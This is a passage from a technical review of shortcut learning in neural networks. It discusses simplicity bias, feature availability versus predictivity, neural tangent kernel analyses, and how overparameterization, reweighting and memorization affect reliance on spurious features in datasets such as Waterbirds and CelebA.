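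In some cases, the easy feature suppressed the harder one even though the harder one was the better predictor. Networks trained to report both features also had representations most similar to those of networks trained on the easy feature alone. With only 256 training examples, however, the harder feature may have been at a disadvantage simply because it takes more data to learn.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "easy" precisely. They measure a feature's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. If a single point on a line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five separate stretches, which the researchers call a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

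Each image in their dataset combines a handwritten digit at the top with a photograph below it, taken from two well-known benchmarks. In one class, the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car, while in the other, the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. Either half is enough to classify the image.

To measure which half of the image a network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that the replaced half no longer indicated the class. The networks' AUC fell to 0.5 with random digits and stayed at 1.0 with random photographs, as expected if they depended only on the digits. This AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and guessing between two equally common classes gives 0.5. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks, so these networks had the capacity to use the photographs but did not.

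The researchers found the same behaviour in synthetic data with one simple coordinate and 49 more complex ones. In one version, they made the simple coordinate uninformative for a tenth of the points, which limits any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a 5-slab and allowed 100% accuracy. The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate. This is worse than an ordinary shortcut because it also lowers accuracy on in-distribution test data.

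The results also conflict with the idea that training finds the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples. A boundary that used all the features would have had a larger margin than the simple one the networks learned.

Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias "extreme" and only conjecture that it extends beyond their datasets. It may be less extreme in photographs, since the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds relied only partly on the background. Unlike a background, a digit looks nearly the same every time, and in this dataset the digit alone is enough to classify every training image correctly, which leaves no errors for a second feature to correct.

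### Single pixels and several equal cues

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020), Malhotra, Evans and Bowers planted the smallest possible cue in images, a single pixel. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as evidence that networks can classify by individual diagnostic pixels instead of larger structures. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) relates the idea to "unlearnable examples", which are images altered with noise designed to make networks trained on them do very badly on ordinary test images. It cites earlier work that explains the noise as a shortcut made of easily learned textures.

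A feature can be easy for a network to use either because it is large or because it is simple to compute. A pixel that always has the same position and value, for example, is tiny but simple to detect.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) planted several equally predictive cues in the data at once. Networks consistently favoured some of them, including colour and, in another task, ethnicity. The researchers also found that far more settings of the weights produce solutions based on the favoured cues than solutions based on the others. The solutions based on favoured cues tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly increase it.

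This fits Chiang and colleagues' evidence, from randomly sampled weights, that the choice of optimizer matters little. Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Ethnicity, for example, is a complicated concept, but a network may be able to predict it from skin tone. This explanation is harder to test, because nobody can compute the shortest program in general.

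### Predictivity and availability as separate quantities

In most of these experiments, researchers controlled how well each feature predicted the label and compared easier features with harder ones, but did not vary the difficulty gradually. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term *availability* for the factors that make a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. They varied predictivity and availability separately, whereas a related theory of "gradient starvation" combines the two in one measure of a feature's strength.

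Their data begin with two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal N\!\left( \begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

Each number therefore tends to have the same sign as the label, with some random variation, and $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the two variations. Predictivity is the probability that the sign is right:

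$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big), \qquad \mu_i = \sqrt2\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1).$$

A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. It receives a vector of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The *amplification* $\alpha_i$ determines how large a feature is in the input, and in an image it could stand for the number of pixels a feature covers. It doesn't affect predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive constant leaves its sign unchanged. The researchers can also pass a feature through layers of a random network before adding it to the input. This *nesting* makes it harder to extract, because a classifier has to undo the layers.

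Using the shortcut isn't always a mistake. If both features carry information about the label, the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network departs from that classifier. They present 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ on an even grid, record each decision $\hat y_i$, and calculate

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s_i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c_i})\Big| \right),$$

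$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}} .$$

With decisions coded as 0 and 1, a model that uses only the shortcut outputs 1 on 450 of the 900 grid points. The first sum is then 450 and the second is 0, so its reliance is 1. A model that uses only the core feature has a reliance of $-1$.

The optimal classifier for this data is a straight line, which linear discriminant analysis can find. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90% and the correlation $\sigma_{sc}$ was 0.6. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal line gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut.

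### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

The researchers trained eight-layer fully connected networks on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

To study the effect of architecture, Hermann and colleagues varied the networks' depth and width while keeping the data fixed, with a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature. They found that deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, but did not report a trend for width.

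They also compared nonlinear networks with linear ones, in which each layer outputs a plain weighted sum. Nonlinear networks had a larger bias, whether they used the tanh function or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU units produced a clear one. When the researchers amplified both features equally but nested the core feature under more random layers, networks favoured the other feature, which was easier to recover.

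These experiments are useful because the optimal classifier is known exactly, so a network that departs from it can't be making rational use of a good predictor. But amplification by a factor of 64 is a severe test, and fully connected networks lack the filters and pooling that determine which image features are easy for a CNN.

### A circle and a square

The same design works with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They started with a circle of 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and made it up to five times as large. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, from random weights.

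When the circle and the square were equally predictive, the network's bias toward the circle increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even if the circle's colour was the worse predictor.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* had already found that networks tend to follow the larger of two objects that indicate different classes. The 2023 experiment also showed that size can outweigh predictivity. A likely reason is that a larger object contributes more when a CNN averages its filters' responses over the image. The result may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover much more of a photograph than the object does. However, backgrounds also differ from objects in colour, texture and variety, and an experiment with a plain circle and square can't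 measure how much those differences matter.

### Changing the background in Waterbirds

Hermann and colleagues then built new training sets from the Waterbirds photographs. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose on test images whose bird and background indicated the same class and fell on those where the two conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. They found a similar pattern in celebrity portraits, with the label "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the other.

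They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird, since predictivity couldn't explain the networks' behaviour. But their optimal classifier recognizes every bird and background without error, while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs makes mistakes. If it often misreads birds but rarely misreads backgrounds, the background is the more reliable evidence for that network, and relying on it is partly rational. The vectors avoid this problem because each hidden number can be read from the input.

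The experiments that alter the images give stronger evidence. The researchers used outlines of the birds to change only the background, or changed the size of the bird, and trained at least 500 networks for each type of alteration. They tested the networks on images where bird and background conflicted. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers:

- enlarged the bird, which leaves less background;
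- removed up to eight cells of a 3 by 3 grid around the bird;
- converted the background to greyscale;
- filtered out the background's fine detail;
- added noise to the background.

Heat maps supported this finding. On the same test images, they highlighted the birds for a network trained on large birds and mainly the background for one trained on small birds. The alterations also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer retrained, though the pretraining appeared to help.

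This shows that changing the background changes what networks use, but availability may not be the only thing that changed. Noise can make a lake unrecognizable, so it reduces how much information about the label the picture contains, as well as how easily a network can extract it. Enlarging the bird likewise makes its details clearer. Amplification in the vector experiments left predictivity exactly the same, but no alteration of a photograph can guarantee that.

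### The neural tangent kernel

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Suppose gradient descent takes a small step to reduce a network's error on an image $x'$. The step changes the weights, so the output for another image $x$ changes too. The size of that change is proportional to

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'),$$

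where $f$ is the network's output and $w$ its weights. This function is the NTK. It is large when correcting the output for one image has a strong effect on the other. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width it keeps its initial value, and training becomes as easy to analyse as linear regression.

The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are the output patterns that it only rescales, each by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. With squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time. The network therefore learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

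To keep the mathematics manageable, Hermann and colleagues study two-layer networks, replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and let the random variation within each class shrink toward zero. In this limit, the positive class is at the point $A\mu = (a_1\mu_1, a_2\mu_2)$ and the negative class is at $-A\mu$, where $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$.

To measure how much the predictor changes when they multiply the $i$-th coordinate of this class centre by a factor $b_i$, they use the normalized alignment $\gamma$ between the original and changed predictors, which is 1 if the two differ only by a positive constant factor. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is the $m$-th derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to $b_i$ at $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. They call a network biased toward the more available feature if it is more sensitive to that feature at the lowest $m$ for which the two sensitivities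 differ in size.

Theorem 3 covers linear networks. For every $m \ge 1$ and any amplifications,

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = 0 .$$

Theorem 4 covers ReLU networks. The difference is zero for $m$ from 1 to 8, and at $m = 9$ it is

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_1 a_2 \mu_1 \mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big).$$

The sign depends only on the last bracket, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean. If both features are equally predictive, this is always the more available feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 60% has a mean of 0.25, so it would need about five times the amplification of a core feature with a predictivity of 90% for the network to be equally sensitive to both. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability bias is inevitable in ReLU networks but absent in linear ones.

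### Does Theorem 3 show that linear networks are unbiased?

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. In this setting the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and the predictor is a multiple of it:

$$f(x) = \frac{\langle A\mu, x\rangle}{2\,\|A\mu\|^2} .$$

Changing $b_1$ or $b_2$ slightly can only multiply this function by a different positive constant, and the normalization removes the constant. The alignment therefore stays at 1 and all its derivatives are zero, however strongly the predictor relies on one of the features.

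To find out how strongly it does, one can write the input in terms of the hidden numbers, $x_i = a_i z_i$. The predictor becomes

$$f = \frac{a_1^2\mu_1 z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2 z_2}{2\,(a_1^2\mu_1^2 + a_2^2\mu_2^2)} .$$

The weight on each hidden feature is proportional to its mean times the square of its amplification. If two features are equally predictive and one is four times as large, it gets 16 times the weight. The linear network in Theorem 3 is therefore strongly biased, in the ordinary sense of the word, toward the more available feature. So was the earlier regression example with inputs 1 and 3, where gradient descent produced a model that took nine tenths of its prediction from the larger input.

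Yet the linear networks in the experiments showed little bias, probably because the data had random variation, which the theorem leaves out. With 3,200 scattered examples, only one weighting of the two features minimizes the squared error. Linear discriminant analysis finds the same weighting, and amplification doesn't affect it, because a network can give a larger feature a proportionally smaller weight. When each class shrinks to a point, many weightings fit equally well, and which one the network learns depends on amplification. A linear model can therefore be biased when several solutions fit the data, as they do for an overparametrized network.

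Theorem 4 has a related weakness. The approximate ReLU kernel has two eigenfunctions: the same linear function as before, and one that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so by itself it can't separate two classes whose centres are mirror images. The alignment changes only because the balance between these two functions changes. In the part of the predictor that separates the classes, the ReLU network weights the features exactly as the linear one does.

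Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 examples per class with slight variation. Both the quadratic kernel and the actual ReLU kernel gave the pattern the theory predicts. This supports the approximations, but the check uses the same measure of sensitivity. The evidence that nonlinear networks are more biased than linear ones therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorems.

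### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* objects to the small-variance assumption for a different reason. Real images within a group vary considerably, and without that variation group sizes would not affect what a linear network has learned by the end of training. The paper keeps the variation and treats each eigenfunction of the kernel as a feature. For linear networks, it proves that when the group centres are about equally far from the origin, features aligned with large groups of similar examples have larger eigenvalues.

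For example, let the bird and the background in the bird photographs each be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and let them match in 95% of the images. One eigenfunction is the sum of the two numbers and the other is their difference. Without variation within groups, their eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the network learns the sum 19 times as fast. The correct rule, the bird alone, is half the sum plus half the difference. By the time the network has learned 95% of the sum, it has learned only 15% of the difference, so it gives the bird a weight of 0.55 and the background 0.40.

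The network would eventually learn the difference too. The formula for the fully trained network shows how variation within the groups changes the outcome, and the table applies it to this example, with the same variance in both numbers.

| Variance within groups | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |

With more variation, the background keeps a substantial weight no matter how long training lasts. But these weights have the lowest squared error of any linear rule on the training distribution, because the background helps when the view of the bird is unclear. Hermann and colleagues compare a model with the best in-distribution classifier, and by that standard this network has little or no shortcut bias. The 2026 theory explains why a shortcut can remain in the best linear solution, while the 2023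 experiments concern networks that rely on a shortcut more than the best solution does.

The paper also reports results for a small CNN with two convolutional layers. Saliency maps for the features with large eigenvalues highlighted the planted patch in images of digits and the background in Waterbirds. The researchers then defined availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's top eigenfunctions. In a fully connected network, the availability of a planted patch increased as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, which agrees with the circle experiment.

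The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds, the researchers gave each group a "shortcut label", which was the label that a trained ResNet-18 most often predicted for it. Because these labels were derived from the network's predictions, it is unsurprising that the predictions matched them slightly better than the true labels (83% against 82%). The shortcut labels did have higher availability, but with the usual classification loss the average difference was 0.015, which is smaller than its spread between runs (0.045).

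In another test, the measure failed to detect a shortcut. The researchers shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its predictions followed the background more closely than the true labels, yet the background had the lower measured availability. The network had first learned to call every image a landbird, which was right for most of the training set, and the measurement mostly reflected this easier shortcut.

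### From planted features to photographs

Experiments with planted features can show that networks favour some cues for reasons other than predictivity, but not which cues those will be in photographs. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favoured shape over texture, the reverse of what Geirhos and colleagues found for networks trained on ImageNet. Both results can be right, because Hermann and Lampinen used bold shapes up to 128 pixels wide and textures of their own design, whereas the fur in a photograph comes with colour and many small contours. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used a similar set of colours, shapes and textures, but made the shapes and textures simpler and left out the random rotation, which was expected to make the task slightly easier without substantially altering the results. Choices like these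 help determine how available each feature is, and there is no single correct way to make them.

The two-feature design also assumes that researchers can list the features. A photograph of a duck contains a bill, feathers, a reflection, a horizon and lens blur, many of which overlap and partly predict one another. Nobody knows how predictive each one is, so researchers can't calculate the optimal classifier they need to measure shortcut bias. If they instead infer that a cue is highly available because a network used it, they can't then use its availability to explain why the network used it. They need to measure availability in some other way, or change it and observe the effect.

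Availability also depends on what a network learned earlier. The 2026 paper trained ResNet-18 from two starting points to tell cats from dogs, using the same photographs, in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, it relied on colour, which was more available than the animal. When it had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the animal was more available and the network relied mostly on that.

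## Whether more parameters make shortcuts worse

A network that relies on a shortcut misclassifies the exceptions in its training set unless it memorizes them, and memorization takes spare parameters. Larger networks might therefore rely more on shortcuts. The experiments with planted features hardly tested this. Hermann and colleagues, for example, found a stronger bias in deeper networks but reported no trend for width.

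The paper usually cited for the claim that more parameters make shortcuts worse is Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 investigation of "why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations". Their result holds for a particular way of training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a result about standard training, but under standard training the 2020 models did badly at every size.

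### Reweighted training on CelebA and Waterbirds

The 2020 study used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset with 162,770 training portraits of celebrities. The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from other hair colours. Gender is the spurious attribute, because very few blond people in the dataset are men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 portraits, less than 1% of the total.

Sagawa and colleagues trained their models with a *reweighted loss*. They divided the loss $\ell_i$ on each example by the share $\hat p_{g_i}$ of the training set that belongs to its group:

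$$\hat R_{\text{reweight}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\ell_i}{\hat p_{g_i}} = \sum_g \big(\text{average loss in group } g\big).$$

In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86 (4,795 divided by 56), and all four groups contribute equally to the total. The method requires someone to label the group of every training image.

For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a ResNet-10, a small CNN, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they computed up to 10,000 random features from the last layer of a frozen ResNet-18. The Waterbirds experiment therefore varies only the capacity to combine existing image features.

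| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the lowest worst-group test error | width 1 | 90 random features |
| Its worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Its worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of large models with zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

As model size increased, average test error fell on both datasets, as expected from double descent, but worst-group error rose. The large models classified every training example in the smallest groups correctly but did worst on new examples from those groups.

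With standard training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. On Waterbirds, large models trained with reweighting did about as badly as models with standard training. Reweighting helped the small models a great deal, and adding parameters removed that benefit, which is a narrower finding than the claim that large networks rely on shortcuts more than small ones.

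The models' ability to fit every training example seems to matter more than their size. When Sagawa and colleagues penalized large weights strongly enough to keep training error above zero, the large reweighted models did much better on the worst group. With this penalty, larger models seemed to do better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, though a small model was still best on CelebA. The penalty didn't fix poor worst-group performance under standard training at any model size.

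### Counting the examples a model has to memorize

The small models learned rules that worked fairly well for every group. The large models could have learned the same rules and memorized the few examples those rules misclassify, but they didn't. Sagawa and colleagues propose that this is because the implicit bias of training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible.

The researchers tested the idea on 3,000 synthetic examples. Each has 100 core numbers, centred on the label ($+1$ or $-1$) with variance 100, and 100 spurious numbers, centred on the spurious attribute with variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples. Random features models trained on these data with the reweighted loss showed the same pattern. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers centred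 the spurious numbers on zero, so that they carried no information, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the shortcut had caused the large models' higher error.

An idealized count shows why using the shortcut can require less memorization. Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces their variance from 100 to 1. The average then has the wrong sign 15.9% of the time, which is the probability that a normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. A model that uses only the core feature would have to memorize those examples. The average of the spurious numbers has a variance of 0.01 and almost never has the wrong sign, so a model that uses only the shortcut would have to memorize just the examples where attribute and label disagree.

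| Training data | Left to memorize with the shortcut | Left to memorize with the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, 90% matching | 300 | about 480 |
| 3,000 examples, 50% matching | 1,500 | about 480 |

By this count, the core feature becomes the less demanding choice once more than about 16% of the examples are mismatched. The simulations match at least the direction of this result. With balanced groups, the large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. More noise in the spurious numbers also reduced the harm from overparametrization, and with enough noise, larger models did better.

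The count compares two rules that each use one feature, but a real model can combine both features, which matters for CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues report that portraits without blond hair outnumber blond ones by 5.71 to 1, and that men and women are nearly balanced among the portraits without blond hair. Women with other hair colours therefore make up roughly 40% of the dataset, and a network that classified every woman as blond would have to memorize more than 60,000 portraits. A network that classified by hair but required stronger evidence of blondness for men would have fewer portraits to memorize, mainly those of blond men. This would fit the high error on blond men, but the synthetic data don't represent a one-sided shortcut of this kind.

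### What Theorem 1 proves

To prove that such a bias can cause the failure, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal N(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\Big(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\Big).$$

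Here $y$ is the label and $a$ is the spurious attribute. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The model can therefore memorize a training example by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of that example's noise vector to its weights. This raises the example's score and hardly changes the score of any other example.

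Memorization makes the weights larger. Raising an example's score by $t$ requires $\alpha = t/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = t^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the sum of squared weights. Memorizing $k$ examples adds about $k$ times as much. Training selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1, so the model memorizes no more than that margin requires.

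The proof builds a solution that ignores the core feature. It gives the spurious number a weight of 1.3125, which is enough for the majority examples. A minority example then scores about $-1.31$, and memorization adds 2.61 to bring it back above 1. The sum of squared weights is therefore about

$$1.72 + 6.8\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A solution that ignores the spurious feature must memorize a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, because the core feature is noisy. Its cost is therefore at least a constant times $n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. If minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut costs less.

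Theorem 1 extends the comparison to solutions that mix the two features. It assumes that

- at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, and there are at least 100 such examples;
- the core feature is noisy, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$;
- the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, with $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples;
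- the noise vectors are not too long, with $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

For every sufficiently large $N$, the trained model then has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least $2/3$, which is worse than random guessing. Without noise features ($N=0$), a model trained with the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below $1/4$. The result for $N=0$ assumes unlimited data, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, a noiseless spurious feature and a minority share of exactly one in 2,001.

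The theorem's conditions are extreme, requiring at least 200,100 training examples and a minority about a hundred times rarer than the mismatched birds in Waterbirds. The theorem shows that spare capacity can turn an acceptable model into a very bad one, but not how often this happens with photographs. It also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature, whereas in photographs the shortcut may only be simpler to compute.

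### Why discarding images works where reweighting fails

Once a model can fit every example, the weights in the loss stop mattering. The logistic loss on an example with a large margin $m$ is about $e^{-m}$. In the synthetic data, a minority example gets nine times the weight of a majority one, and

$$9\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 9)} .$$

The extra weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ from the margin. This matters early in training, when margins are small. But a model that classifies everything correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a difference of 2.2 becomes negligible. Gradient descent on a linear model eventually reaches the same decision boundary with or without reweighting. A small model never reaches this stage because it keeps getting some examples wrong, and the example weights determine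 which mistakes add most to the loss.

Discarding majority examples changes the solution. Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest before training. In the synthetic data, this would leave 600 examples, and the shortcut would disagree with the label in half of them. A model that relied on the shortcut would still have to memorize those 300 examples, while one that relied on the core feature would have to memorize only about 95.

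The balanced subset of CelebA contained 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with reweighting. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). With standard training on all the images, however, the widest network had an average error of 4.6%, so protecting the worst group more than doubled the average error. In CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data, larger models trained on balanced subsets had lower average and worst-group errors than smaller ones.

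Later experiments with modern networks give some support to this account. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ConvNeXtV2 until it had almost no training loss. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, which requires no knowledge of the spurious attribute. On CelebA, they gave blond portraits either a larger weight in the loss or a higher chance of selection. In both cases, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the few blond men, whose portraits were weighted more heavily or sampled far more often than non-blond ones. The fading influence of the weights would produce a similar decline, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

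Discarding training data helps only if it makes examples that contradict the shortcut more common. When LaBonte and colleagues discarded non-blond portraits until the classes were equal in size, worst-group accuracy improved because blond men became a larger share of the data. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds in the same way lowered worst-group accuracy. This removed more than two thirds of the landbirds on water, and those that remained were as rare among landbirds as before.

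### When the core feature is reliable

Memorization can also protect a shortcut that has larger values than the core feature, not just one that is less noisy. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar linear model in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The shortcut matches the label in only 90% of the training examples, but its values are five times as large, so the model learns it faster.

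Without noise features, the model first used the shortcut to fit the majority examples. The minority examples still had a high loss, so training continued until the model relied on the core feature. It then classified new minority examples correctly. With noise features, the model memorized the minority examples instead. Its training loss reached zero, so no error remained to push it toward the core feature.

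Their Theorem 2.2 states this as a limit for large datasets. The trained model classifies every new example correctly if the noise is negligible, but its predictions follow the spurious attribute alone if the noise is substantial. The theorem requires only that the number of noise dimensions be much larger than $\log n$, which makes any two noise vectors nearly orthogonal. This condition seems too weak, since a linear model can memorize many examples at once only if the number of noise dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. The result is more convincing for models that are overparametrized in that sense.

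Removing the noise features doesn't always help. Bayat and colleagues also fitted a curve to data with errors in the targets. With slight noise in the inputs, the model learned the true curve and used the noise to fit the errors, which is the benign overfitting described earlier. With more input noise, it learned the true curve only partly. With no input noise, it could fit every wrong target only by distorting the curve, and it failed on new data. The ability to memorize exceptions therefore helps when they are mistakes, even though it does harm when they are the best evidence against a shortcut.

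### A hidden penalty in wide models

The studies so far concern classification, and most of the theory involves reweighting or rare groups. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse regression with an ordinary squared loss and no group labels. Each input $z = [x, y]$ has $d$ core numbers $x$, which might describe a boat, and $d$ spurious numbers $y$, which might describe the blue background. The target $g$ is a linear function of $x$ plus noise, so the background correlates with the target only through $x$ and adds no information once $x$ is known.

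To measure how much a model $f$ uses the background, they keep the background, replace the boat with an independently drawn object $\tilde x$, and compute

$$\mathcal C = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f([\tilde x, y]),\, g\big),$$

where $g$ is still the target of the original image. If the output still varies with that target, the background must be responsible. A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal C = 0$.

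Ordinary linear regression has no systematic tendency to use the shortcut in this setting, provided that there are at least as many examples as parameters ($n \ge 2d$) and no penalty on the weights. Its solution is

$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, which are zero for the background, $Z$ contains the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the targets. This noise averages to zero, so the expected value of $\mathcal C$ is zero. A particular training set can still give a small non-zero value, which shrinks as the dimension grows if there are many more examples than dimensions.

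A penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of squared weights changes this, as the earlier example shows. Bird and background are two numbers that match in 95% of the images, so their correlation is 0.9. The target is the bird, and there is unlimited data.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | $\mathcal C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
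| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.07 |

The penalty favours spreading the weight over two correlated features, because two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. A very large penalty shrinks the whole output, which lowers $\mathcal C$. Penalties of 0.1 and 1 give the same weights as within-group variation of 0.1 and 1 did in the earlier analysis of kernel eigenfunctions.

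Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core numbers of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where $\mathcal C$ is positive and still rising. A programmer who tunes the penalty on held-out images from the same source would therefore end up with a model that relies somewhat on the background.

Overparametrized models can behave as if they had such a penalty even without one. The researchers trained a wide two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. Unlike linear regression, the network relied on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they used a random features model, $f(z) = \phi(Vz)\cdot\theta$, where $V$ is a fixed random matrix, $p$ is the number of features, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh.

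The explanation depends on how similar two training examples look to the model. If $\Phi$ holds the random features of all $n$ examples and $p$ is much larger than $n$, then

$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{p} \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{ZZ^\top}{2d} + \tilde\mu^2 I .$$

The number $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of $\phi$, and $\tilde\mu^2$ collects the squared sizes of all its nonlinear parts. The first term is the similarity that linear regression uses. The second gives each example an extra similarity to itself alone, which the model can use to memorize it, much as the noise vectors do in Theorem 1. A penalty in linear regression adds exactly such a term, $n\lambda I$, to $ZZ^\top$. The wide model therefore makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an *effective* penalty of

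$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the explicit penalty, if there is one.

Bombari and Mondelli give an example with $d = 400$, $n = 2{,}000$ and no explicit penalty. For tanh, the ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ is roughly 0.1, so

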